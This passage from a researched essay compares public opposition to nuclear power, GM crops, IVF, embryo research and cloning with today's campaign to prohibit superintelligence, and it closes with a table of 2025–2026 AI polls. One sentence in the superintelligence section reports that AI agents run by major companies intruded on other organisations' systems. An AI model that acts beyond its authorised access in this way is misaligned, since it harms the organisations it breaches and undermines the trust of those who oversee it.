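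These costs are hard to separate completely from the protests. Campaigners demanded stricter rules and challenged licences, and a rule that changed halfway through construction could force builders to tear out finished work while interest accumulated on their loans. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits protesters with starting whatever safety culture the American industry had. On that view, some of the additional cost paid for safety that the industry should have provided from the start. But protest doesn't explain all of the increase, because costs also rose in France, where protesters had much less influence over construction.

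Nuclear power's competitors had their own reasons to encourage fear of it. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that the growth of nuclear power slowed after Chernobyl mainly in democracies. In the United States, members of Congress who received donations from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions made more speeches against it but did not speak more about other safety issues, so a general concern for safety is a less likely explanation.

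These findings are good evidence that fossil fuel interests took advantage of Chernobyl, but weaker evidence that the accident caused most of the decline. Worldwide, about 20 reactors a year started up in the 15 years before 1986, compared with four in 1991. Utilities would usually have had to order a reactor by the early 1980s for it to open in 1991, so much of the fall reflects decisions they made before Chernobyl.

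In the United States, weak demand and rising costs probably did more than protest to end the boom, and the accident made a recovery harder. Costs explain much less in Austria and Germany, where politicians abandoned already-built reactors.

### The price of closing reactors

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what Germany lost by closing ten reactors between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records to predict each power plant's electricity output from demand, fuel prices, the weather and other conditions. They ran the model with and without the closures and treated the difference as the effect of the policy.

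The closures removed an average of about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants replaced more than half of it, and imports, gas and brown coal supplied most of the rest. Renewable power was growing quickly, but in the model it would have grown without the closures too, and would have replaced coal instead. Jarvis and colleagues calculated the pollution from the additional fuel and used existing estimates of how many people such pollution kills to arrive at more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from those deaths.

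A second calculation, using readings from air pollution monitors near the plants, put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion a year instead of $8.7 billion, which implies roughly half as many deaths. The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), gives a lower total, between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. The closures raised coal burning, so it is more certain that they caused deaths than how many. The number depends on disputed estimates of how harmful small increases in pollution are.

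The closures also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of waste to store. The working paper cites an estimate that Fukushima will cost between $330 billion and $750 billion over forty years. Even with the highest accident cost and the lowest closure cost, the closures would break even only if the closed reactors had been likely to have an accident like Fukushima roughly every two centuries. Reactors worldwide have had two accidents of the highest severity in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten reactors would have one every thousand years. Two accidents are a poor basis for a forecast, but anyone defending the closures on safety grounds would have to believe that German reactors were several times more dangerous than the world average.

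In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans nevertheless supported the policy. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that a reactor accident is easy to picture, especially for people who remember Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a death from heart or lung disease to a particular coal plant. Neither the people who died because of the closures nor their families knew the cause, so they could not form a movement as the farmers of Wyhl had. In Japan the harm was just as hard to see. Jarvis and colleagues cite research by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, who found that after the country shut its reactors, electricity prices rose, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather.

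### Nuclear power since the energy crisis

Fear of depending on Russian gas changed opinion on nuclear power faster than decades of safety statistics had. When Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought the decision was wrong and 34% thought it was right. Friedrich Merz, chancellor since 2025, has called the exit a serious mistake, but the reactors' owners have been dismantling them and show no wish to restart them. Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law in May 2025. In the United States, the share of adults who favoured building more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center.

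Majority support among voters has not always been enough to reopen a nuclear plant. Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum that August, about three-quarters of voters supported restarting it, subject to a safety check, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

AI has added to demand for nuclear power. Data centres need electricity day and night, and technology companies can pay more than the usual price for a reliable low-carbon supply. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Amazon, Google and Meta have also signed nuclear deals. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered regulators to license reactors faster and set a goal of having ten large ones under construction by 2030. The technology companies' purchases address the financial problems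 that did most to stop American construction, but they also give people who distrust AI companies a new reason to object to a reactor.

### Europe's halt on modified crops

GM crops arrived in Europe at a bad time, just after a British food safety scandal. For years ministers had assured the public that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" was safe to eat, but in March 1996 they admitted that it had probably given people a fatal brain disease. The first shipments of American GM soybeans arrived that autumn, mixed with ordinary beans, and officials again told shoppers there was nothing to worry about.

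From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops, although no law imposed the halt. Approvals needed the support of member governments, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. The new rules took effect in April 2004, and the European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn the following month. The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules but did not decide whether GM food was safe.

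By 2004 supermarkets had already given opponents of GM food much of what they wanted. British shoppers were at first willing to buy it. In 1996 Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling a purée of GM tomatoes, plainly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well for more than two years. In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, later judged the experiments flawed, but by then newspapers were campaigning against "Frankenstein food". Iceland, a frozen-food chain, had already removed GM ingredients from its own products. In 1999 most of its larger rivals did the same, along with big food manufacturers and several supermarkets on the Continent.

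Dropping GM crops was an easy choice for retailers. Most of the early ones resisted insects or weedkillers, which helped farmers but gave shoppers no better taste and little visible saving. A supermarket that dropped them lost almost nothing, while one that kept them risked losing customers to a competitor. Like the English farmers who could return to the flail after the Swing riots, supermarkets could give up the technology with little loss. A minority of shoppers who cared strongly was therefore enough to change the whole market, and after that European farmers had little reason to plant a crop that food companies would not buy.

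### Playing God and owning seeds

The campaign against GM crops drew on religious objections and a sense that the crops were unnatural, as well as concerns about health. In June 1998 Prince Charles, an organic farmer, wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* that genetic modification took mankind into "realms that belong to God, and to God alone". Many people without his faith had a similar feeling. In a 2010 survey for the European Commission, about 70% of Europeans agreed that GM food was fundamentally unnatural.

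Other opponents were angry at the seed companies, especially Monsanto, which sold both a weedkiller and the crops that could survive it. Farmers who bought its patented seed had to agree not to save any for the next year. In 1998 the US government and an American company that Monsanto planned to buy received a joint patent on a way to make plants whose seeds would not germinate. Critics called it "terminator" technology. Monsanto promised in 1999 not to use it, but the episode had persuaded many people that the company wanted to control the world's food.

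These complaints reinforced each other. People who thought GM food was unnatural were more ready to believe it was harmful, and they were less likely to trust safety assurances from a company they thought greedy. Some opponents also took direct action. In July 1999 Greenpeace activists led by Lord Melchett, himself a farmer, cut down a trial crop of GM maize in Norfolk. They admitted it but argued that they were protecting neighbouring fields from its pollen. In 2000 a jury acquitted them of criminal damage, showing more sympathy than juries had shown the Luddites.

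### American adoption and the evidence on safety

The Food and Drug Administration decided in 1992 that food from GM plants generally needed no special approval or label. American farmers began planting GM soybeans, maize and cotton on a large scale in 1996, and GM varieties now cover more than 90% of the land planted with each crop. Most of the harvest became animal feed, oil or syrup, so American shoppers rarely had to decide about it.

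In a 2018 Pew survey, 49% of American adults thought GM food was worse for health than other food. Public opinion in Europe and the United States differed less than farming did. European shoppers had labels, retailers competing to exclude GM food, governments that could block approvals and a recent food scandal. Americans had few of these, so those with doubts rarely had a way to stop GM crops.

Europe's rejection of GM crops has also been partial. Spanish farmers grow an insect-resistant GM maize that the Union approved in 1998. European livestock eat millions of tonnes of imported GM soya every year, and their meat and milk carry no GM label. A complete ban would have raised the price of meat, and neither farmers nor governments pressed for one. Still, Europe's refusal influenced what Americans grew. Monsanto shelved its GM wheat in 2004, partly because foreign buyers had threatened to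 stop buying any American wheat.

The fullest review of the evidence is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The committee examined more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. It also compared long-term health records in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little. It found no pattern in cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, autism, coeliac disease or food allergies that GM food could explain.

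Comparing whole populations could miss a small effect, and the committee noted that many of the animal studies were too small to detect one. Still, a large danger to consumers would almost certainly have appeared by then. The committee found less support for some of the industry's other claims. Insect-resistant crops had reduced insecticide use, but weeds had become resistant to the weedkiller that farmers sprayed on GM fields, and national figures showed no sign that GM crops had made yields grow faster than before.

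The European Union has begun to loosen its rules for newer methods. In December 2025, negotiators for its governments and Parliament agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the GM rules, reasoning that conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. The strict rules still apply to older kinds of GM crops.

### Golden Rice

Rich countries lost little by refusing the first GM crops, since European shoppers could easily buy something else. Refusal could do much more harm in poor countries. Golden Rice, which scientists first described in 2000, contains a substance that the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children, mainly in Africa and South Asia. Wesseler and Zilberman, in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay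 in introducing the rice.

That figure assumes that the rice was ready and that opposition was what held it back. Early versions contained too little of the nutrient, and breeders then struggled to match the yields of the varieties farmers already grew. Strict regulation and the destruction of a field trial in the Philippines in 2013 also delayed the rice, but nobody knows by how much. Supplements and a more varied diet can also prevent the deficiency, and many critics would rather have spent the money on those.

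In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permit, ruling that scientists had not settled whether the crop was safe for people and the environment. Opponents did not have to prove that the rice was dangerous. Supporters could estimate how many children it might save but could not identify them.

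## Test-tube babies, embryo research and human cloning

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) joins an egg and a sperm in a laboratory dish, and a doctor then transfers the embryo to a woman's womb. Before the first such birth, in 1978, critics condemned IVF on the grounds that scientists were taking over God's role and turning human life into a product, objections that critics of mind uploading now repeat. IVF has since become routine medicine. Embryo research provoked similar objections, and Britain allowed it within a strict time limit. Human cloning has gained almost no acceptance, and many countries ban its use to produce a child.

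### The case against IVF before 1978

The physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe developed IVF in England, mainly for women whose blocked fallopian tubes kept eggs from reaching the womb. In 1971 the Medical Research Council, which funds research with public money, refused them a grant. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it cited ethical doubts and the lack of earlier trials in other primates. The next year a cover story in the British magazine *Nova* suggested that test-tube babies were "the biggest threat since the atom bomb".

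In the United States the most influential critics were Paul Ramsey, a Methodist theologian at Princeton, and Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who turned to ethics. Both argued that nobody could know whether fertilisation in a dish harmed children until some had been born that way, and those children could not consent to the experiment. Nor could doctors defend the risk as treatment, since the patient did not yet exist and had no illness to cure. According to the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *2007 Paul Ramsey Award Winner* (2007), Ramsey held that researchers could find out whether they were harming children only by being willing to harm them. Kass asked in the title of a 1971 article whether IVF meant "Unethical Experiments on the Unborn", and US Congress' *Genetic Engineering* reprinted the article for legislators.

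Taken strictly, this argument would forbid the first use of any technique that affects conception. Ordinary conception also exposes a child to risks without its consent, and a child conceived by IVF would otherwise not have existed. These replies shift the question from whether any risk is acceptable to how much is. Each healthy birth weakened the argument by giving later patients some evidence of safety, but it could not prove that the first attempt had been right, because a reckless decision can still turn out well. Researchers have since found somewhat higher rates of premature birth and birth defects among IVF children. Some of the difference comes from the parents' infertility and from twin pregnancies, and few people now think the difference is large enough to justify a ban.

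Ramsey and Kass also argued that making life in a dish was wrong in itself, so evidence that the babies were healthy could not meet their objection. Ramsey believed that God had joined sexual love to procreation and that people should not separate them. Kass made a more secular case. In The Public Interest's *Making Babies* (1972), he warned that the technological conquest of nature was about to extend to human beings. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Genetic Genie* summarises his later view that moving procreation from the home to the laboratory turns it into "manufacture". Kass feared that parents would come to see children as manufacturers see products, as things to be chosen and, if defective, discarded.

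### Louise Brown and public opinion

Louise Brown was born in Oldham, near Manchester, on 25 July 1978. Most newspaper reporters wrote about a couple who had longed for a baby and now had one. They could instead have concentrated on the technique and what else scientists might do with it, or made a scandal of her family. *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’*, a study of the British press, points out that her father had stayed married to someone else well into his relationship with her mother. Television coverage was similar. *Looking into the Test Tube* describes a documentary, made with Edwards and Steptoe's help, that lingered on the blonde, blue-eyed baby at six weeks old.

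Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults between 4 and 7 August, less than two weeks after the birth. According to Kiefer, in *Gallup Brain*, 93% had heard of the baby, 60% favoured IVF and 28% opposed it. 53% said they would use IVF themselves if they could not otherwise have a child.

The Gallup result does not necessarily show the sudden conversion that writers often describe. An article on vLex contrasts it with a 1969 Harris poll, in which a majority of Americans thought that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", but the two polls asked different questions. Gallup's mentioned the benefit to childless couples as a reason to favour IVF, and the only reason it gave for opposing it was that the procedure was "not natural". Someone who thought IVF was against God's will in 1969 could still have wanted a childless couple to have it in 1978.

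The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* goes further and accuses some people of rewriting history. It says the first reaction to Brown's birth was joy, and that the story of early horror became useful once cloning and "designer babies" met public opposition. If most people never felt much horror, IVF is poor evidence that horror fades. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Editors, funders and some scientists were clearly hostile before 1978, but nobody asked the public the same question before and after the birth, so the size of any change is unknown.

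Support is now much wider. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* found that 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable in May 2024 and 10% considered it morally wrong. *Beliefs, attitudes and funding of assisted reproductive technology*, a survey of more than 6,000 people in six European countries, also found favourable attitudes, though respondents overestimated how often treatment succeeds. Familiarity and better results have probably both helped. About 1 in 32 births in Britain result from IVF, according to *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing from the country's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The chance that a transferred fresh embryo leads to a birth rose from 8% in 1991 to 31% in 2023.

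### Church teaching and believers' conduct

The Catholic Church did not follow public opinion. *Donum Vitae* (1987), issued by the Vatican's doctrinal office, taught that IVF was wrong even when a married couple used their own egg and sperm and no embryo died. It argued, much as Ramsey had, that a child should come from the sexual union of husband and wife, which IVF replaces with a technical procedure. It also required people to treat an embryo as a person from conception, which ruled out discarding embryos or experimenting on them. The Church has kept this position since.

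The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, did not pass a resolution on IVF until June 2024. Four months earlier, the Alabama Supreme Court had ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful-death law, and clinics had suspended treatment until legislators protected them from lawsuits. The resolution affirmed an embryo's right to life and asked Baptists to use only reproductive technologies that respected it. Unlike the Vatican, the Baptists did not condemn every use of IVF. Many Jewish and Muslim authorities allow it for married couples.

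Many believers do not share their leaders' objections. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, more than six in ten Catholics and a similar share of white evangelical Protestants said access to IVF was a good thing. The survey measured approval rather than behaviour, but the results make it unlikely that doctrine alone stops many infertile Catholics from seeking IVF.

Some of this gap may arise because people judge IVF separately from what happens to the embryos. In the Gallup poll, 43% of Americans thought it wrong to destroy frozen embryos created by IVF. Since 82% accepted IVF, at least a quarter of respondents must have held both views, although clinics commonly create more embryos than they transfer. A couple can reconcile the two by storing their spare embryos indefinitely or donating them. Others may never have considered what happens to the embryos, or may think their own case is different.

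Official teaching can still determine what the law allows. Costa Rica's constitutional court halted IVF in 2000, ruling that embryos have a right to life, and treatment resumed only after the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against the country in 2012. In Italy, a 2004 law severely restricted IVF. The bishops urged Catholics not to vote in a referendum on relaxing it the next year, and turnout fell far below the required 50%. Judges later removed most of the restrictions. A church may therefore have more influence over what legislators permit than over whether its members use a treatment once it is available.

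### The 14-day limit

IVF also gave scientists human embryos to study outside the body. Britain's government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to decide what research scientists should be allowed to do on them. Its 1984 report recommended letting licensed researchers keep an embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a faint line that marks where the body's head-to-tail axis will form, appears at about that time. Until then the embryo can split into twins, so some people doubt that it is yet an individual.

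The 14-day limit was also practical. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock's remark that "everyone can count up to 14". Inspectors can check a date in a laboratory's records far more easily than a judgement about an embryo's moral status.

Parliament was at first hostile to any embryo research. In February 1985 the Commons voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to stop it, and the bill failed only because opponents used up the available time. Veitch, in *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo*, reported that ministers then offered members a choice between licensed experiments and what amounted to a ban. Scientists campaigned for the next few years alongside infertile couples and families with inherited diseases. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research, and that year's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act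 put the 14-day limit into law.

For decades the limit hardly restricted scientists. *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (Greely, 2022) explains that nobody knew how to keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor wonders whether the limit was ever a moral constraint, or merely a sign to the public that some things were off limits to scientists. If it was merely a sign, its long survival is weak evidence that researchers would accept a restriction that hindered their work.

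Stronger evidence comes from the years since 2016, when two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it. Many scientists think the rule prevents useful work, but they have obeyed it. They have done so partly because a laboratory that broke the rule would risk losing its permission to do any embryo research, and its staff would risk prosecution. Scientists also had reason to protect a bargain that had given them a legal right to work on embryos.

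### Proposals to extend the limit

They are now trying to change the law. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research replaced its own 14-day guideline with conditions for studying older embryos, Courthouse News reported. In November 2024 the HFEA recommended a longer limit in Britain that would let researchers apply case by case to go up to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

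On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended extending the limit on embryo research from 14 days to 30. The extra time would let researchers watch the neural tube close, a step that goes wrong in spina bifida, and see organs begin to form. The council expects the work to lead to fewer miscarriages and more successful IVF. Researchers would have to justify a specific time limit for each project that went beyond 14 days. The council's working group also considered a 56-day limit, but the public supported it less, according to Xu's report for *China Science Daily* (2026).

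The council had consulted more than 200 people, about 100 of them at a citizens' summit. Sciencewise, which helped to commission the exercise, reports in *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) that most participants wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to set it. Many thought research must stop before an embryo can feel pain. Nobody asked them to vote on a specific limit, so they did not choose 30 days.

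Opponents of the change include people who accept IVF. The Bishop of Chelmsford told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the 14-day limit "should not be overstepped", because individual identity matters to moral status (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Chelmsford speaks in debate on fertility treatments*, 2026). In the same debate, Baroness Deech, a former head of the HFEA, said that fertility medicine had helped the bishop, among others, to have a family (Hansard, 2026). Anti-abortion campaigners reject research on embryos of any age, and called the new plan "extreme and inhumane" (LifeNews, *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts*, 2026).

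Smajdor objects that the public hears about future cures from the scientists who would gain most from a longer limit, and she thinks their earlier promises about embryonic stem cells were exaggerated. The bioethicist Ben Hurlbut, whom Xu quotes, grants that studying later embryos would probably yield discoveries but denies that discoveries justify removing an ethical boundary. He observes that doctors may not destroy groups of neurons in a living volunteer's brain, even if the volunteer consents and the knowledge would be valuable. Supporters reply that a 30-day embryo is still far from being able to feel anything.

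Parliament would have to change the law to extend the limit, and ministers said in June that they had no time for this in the current session, so it remains 14 days. Some opponents of the original compromise correctly predicted that scientists would ask for a longer limit once they could make use of the existing one.

### American limits on stem cell funding

The United States controlled embryo research mainly by withholding money. The government stopped funding IVF research in the 1970s, and since 1996 Congress has barred federal spending on research that destroys embryos. IVF spread anyway in private clinics, and the government had less influence over how people used it because it had refused to fund it. Deech described the American fertility business to the Lords as the "Wild West", with few of the rules that Britain's licensing system imposes.

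The dispute intensified after 1998, when scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue in the body. Collecting them destroys the embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support work only on cell lines that already existed. The embryos used for those lines were already dead, so he hoped to pay for research without encouraging anyone to destroy more. His administration spoke of more than 60 lines, but only about 21 became available to researchers. Bush also set up a council on bioethics, chaired by Kass.

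The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated the effect in 2012 by comparing American publications with those of other countries and with related fields. American output on embryonic stem cells was 35 to 40% lower than they would have expected. Most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite universities, and those with foreign collaborators, then closed much of the gap. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, partly to replace the missing federal money.

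The funding limits therefore slowed the research for a few years and concentrated it in richer institutions, but did not stop it. President Barack Obama lifted the limits in 2009. By then scientists had learned to turn ordinary skin cells into cells much like embryonic ones, an alternative that few people found objectionable.

### Human cloning

To clone an animal, scientists remove the nucleus from an egg and replace it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. In reproductive cloning they transfer the resulting embryo to a womb, while in therapeutic cloning they keep it in the laboratory as a source of stem cells. In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell and the only lamb from 277 attempts. Governments soon began to outlaw human reproductive cloning, and Britain did so in 2001.

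Almost every country at the United Nations wanted to ban human reproductive cloning, but they failed to agree on a treaty. Costa Rica, the United States and others also wanted to ban therapeutic cloning, because it creates and destroys embryos. Britain, China and India opposed reproductive cloning but wanted to keep therapeutic cloning research legal. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, calling on states to ban all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The vote was 84 in favour and 34 against, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). Singapore's delegate, who voted against, complained that members had lost the chance to ban reproductive cloning even though they still unanimously wanted to.

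Americans have not come to accept human cloning as they may have come to accept IVF. Gallup has asked regularly since 2001 whether cloning humans is morally acceptable, and fewer than one in five respondents have said yes each time. Congress never passed a general ban because senators disagreed about research in the same way as the delegates in New York. Even so, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created human life, announced the birth of one in December 2002 but never produced any evidence.

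### Why IVF won acceptance and cloning did not

Most people first heard of IVF at about the time it produced a healthy child, whereas they knew cloning from sheep, and many cloned animals died before birth or soon after. Chinese scientists had to transfer 79 embryos to clone two macaques in 2018. The timing of legislation also mattered. Edwards and Steptoe had been refused a grant but broke no law, so Louise Brown was born before Parliament had decided anything about IVF. Many governments outlawed reproductive cloning before anyone could attempt it with reasonable safety, so a healthy cloned child, who might change people's minds, cannot legally be created in those countries. Ramsey's argument from risk still applies to cloning because nobody has produced the kind of evidence that weakened it for IVF.

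However, a technology can win approval without a visible success. British MPs approved embryo research in 1990, when most of the benefits scientists promised were still in the future. Those scientists had influence, and patients spoke up for them. Reproductive cloning had few such allies. Most scientists who defended therapeutic cloning were willing to see reproductive cloning banned, partly to protect their own work, and so were the governments that sided with them at the United Nations.

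The difference between the users is less clear. Newspapers wrote about dictators and millionaires copying themselves, but cloning could also appeal to a couple who produce no eggs or sperm, and they deserve as much sympathy as the Browns. Such a couple can, however, use a donor's eggs or sperm, or adopt, and lose only the genetic tie. A woman with blocked tubes in 1978 had worse alternatives, because surgery often failed and adoption would not give her the pregnancy she wanted. Society therefore loses little by refusing cloning, as British supermarkets lost little by refusing GM tomatoes.

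These explanations all predict the same result, so we cannot tell from two cases which mattered most. People may also judge cloning to be worse than IVF. An IVF baby has a genetic mother and father like anyone else, whereas a clone would share the genes of someone who had already lived and might grow up under pressure to repeat that person's life. If this is the main reason people oppose cloning, a healthy clone would change fewer minds than Louise Brown did.

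Like IVF, uploading would have sympathetic users, such as a dying patient who wants to stay with her children. It would also have no ready substitute, since medicine cannot prevent death, although people who expect an afterlife may see no need to upload. It could attract more powerful backers than cloning had, including technology companies and rich people who fear death.

Mind uploading would have more difficulty producing an equivalent of Louise Brown. Doctors could examine her, and anyone could see that she was a baby. An upload might recall its childhood and report that it felt well, and critics could still reply that the patient was dead and a replica was talking. Legislators might also act before any upload existed, as they did with cloning. A ban would be easy to pass while nobody could scan a whole human brain, because it would hinder researchers as little as the 14-day limit did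 in 1990. Pressure to lift it would come later, when the first patients could expect to use the technology.

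## The campaign to prohibit superintelligence and what polls show

A growing campaign wants governments to ban superintelligence, as many banned human cloning before anyone could attempt it safely. Since 2025 its supporters have signed statements, fasted outside company offices and gone to court. In American polls, most people think AI is moving too fast, and hardly anyone wants it to speed up. But far fewer choose a ban when pollsters offer strict safety rules as an alternative, and few voters rank AI among their most important issues.

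### From open letters to a lawsuit

The campaign's main organiser is the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major laboratory paused.

In October 2025 the institute released a shorter and more drastic statement, demanding that the development of superintelligence be prohibited until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable, and until there was "strong public buy-in". According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the signatories included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser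 Susan Rice. Five Nobel laureates signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, an early supporter of Donald Trump. The institute funds Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.

People who agree on so little could sign together because they did not have to agree on a reason. The preamble mentions lost jobs, lost freedom and dignity, and human extinction. The statement demands a moratorium until there is both scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in. People could withhold their buy-in for any reason, including a belief that superintelligence would be an idol or that a few companies would own it. The statement does not define how to measure buy-in or which country's public would have to give it.

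Critics of a prohibition argue that nobody can show a system to be safe without building something like it, so a ban on development could block the research needed to lift the ban. They add that a ban would postpone any cures that superintelligence might find, and that a country that stopped might fall behind. President Trump makes this last argument about China. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him telling reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Supporters of a prohibition reply that nobody wins a race to build something its makers cannot control, and that researchers can learn a lot about control from today's weaker systems.

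Far fewer people have joined protests than have signed statements. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a founder of the group Stop AI, fasted for weeks outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind in London and asked its head, Demis Hassabis, to promise a halt if rival companies agreed to one. On 29 September 2026 demonstrators gathered outside a San Francisco conference held by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows what its caption calls a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

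A few people have threatened or used violence. Wired reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after an alleged threat from someone formerly associated with Stop AI. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man. PauseAI, another campaign group, condemned the attack. Both groups reject destroying property, which was the Luddites' main tactic.

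Public attention surged in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged current models low-risk. Hendrix notes that AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems in the preceding months, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to moderate its pace.

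The extra attention does not seem to have made Americans more hostile to AI in general. In late September, 53% told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

On 12 November 2026 several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Campaigners can win in court without majority support, but legislators wrote those laws mainly to deal with deceptive and unscrupulous business conduct, so a judge would have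 to interpret them very broadly to halt a whole field of research.

### Who ran the polls

Some of the polls that campaigners cite come from organisations that want AI regulated. The Future of Life Institute released one with its 2025 statement and summarised it in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). A public affairs firm did the fieldwork, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the results in more detail. The AI Policy Institute also favours regulation, but in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) it interprets its own poll as showing little support for a ban.

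Three other polls have sponsors with less at stake. Quinnipiac University pays for its own poll. CBS News worked with the polling company YouGov on the survey in *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll by AP-NORC, a joint centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

It is unclear whether anyone commissioned the two most recent polls. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports one, which Bryson Gillette published under its own name in October 2026. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) discusses the results of the other, by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works mainly for Democrats.

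| Poll | Fieldwork | Sample | Who paid | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Future of Life Institute | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never; 34% only once shown to be safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute | 10 to 11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI? | 66% standards; 21% ban |
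| CBS News | 16 to 18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | CBS News | What should companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop; 43% slow down; 37% keep the pace; 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac University | 24 to 27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Quinnipiac University | Should companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety? | 30% stop; 47% slow down; 14% keep the pace; 5% speed up |
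| AP-NORC, described by Labow | 24 to 28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% not fast enough |
| Bryson Gillette, described by Mousicos | Late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Unclear | Do you oppose companies building superintelligence? | 58% oppose |
| Blue Rose Research, described by Teslo | Published November 2026 | Just over 2,000 adults | Unclear | Would you push a button to stop AI from advancing? | 58% yes |

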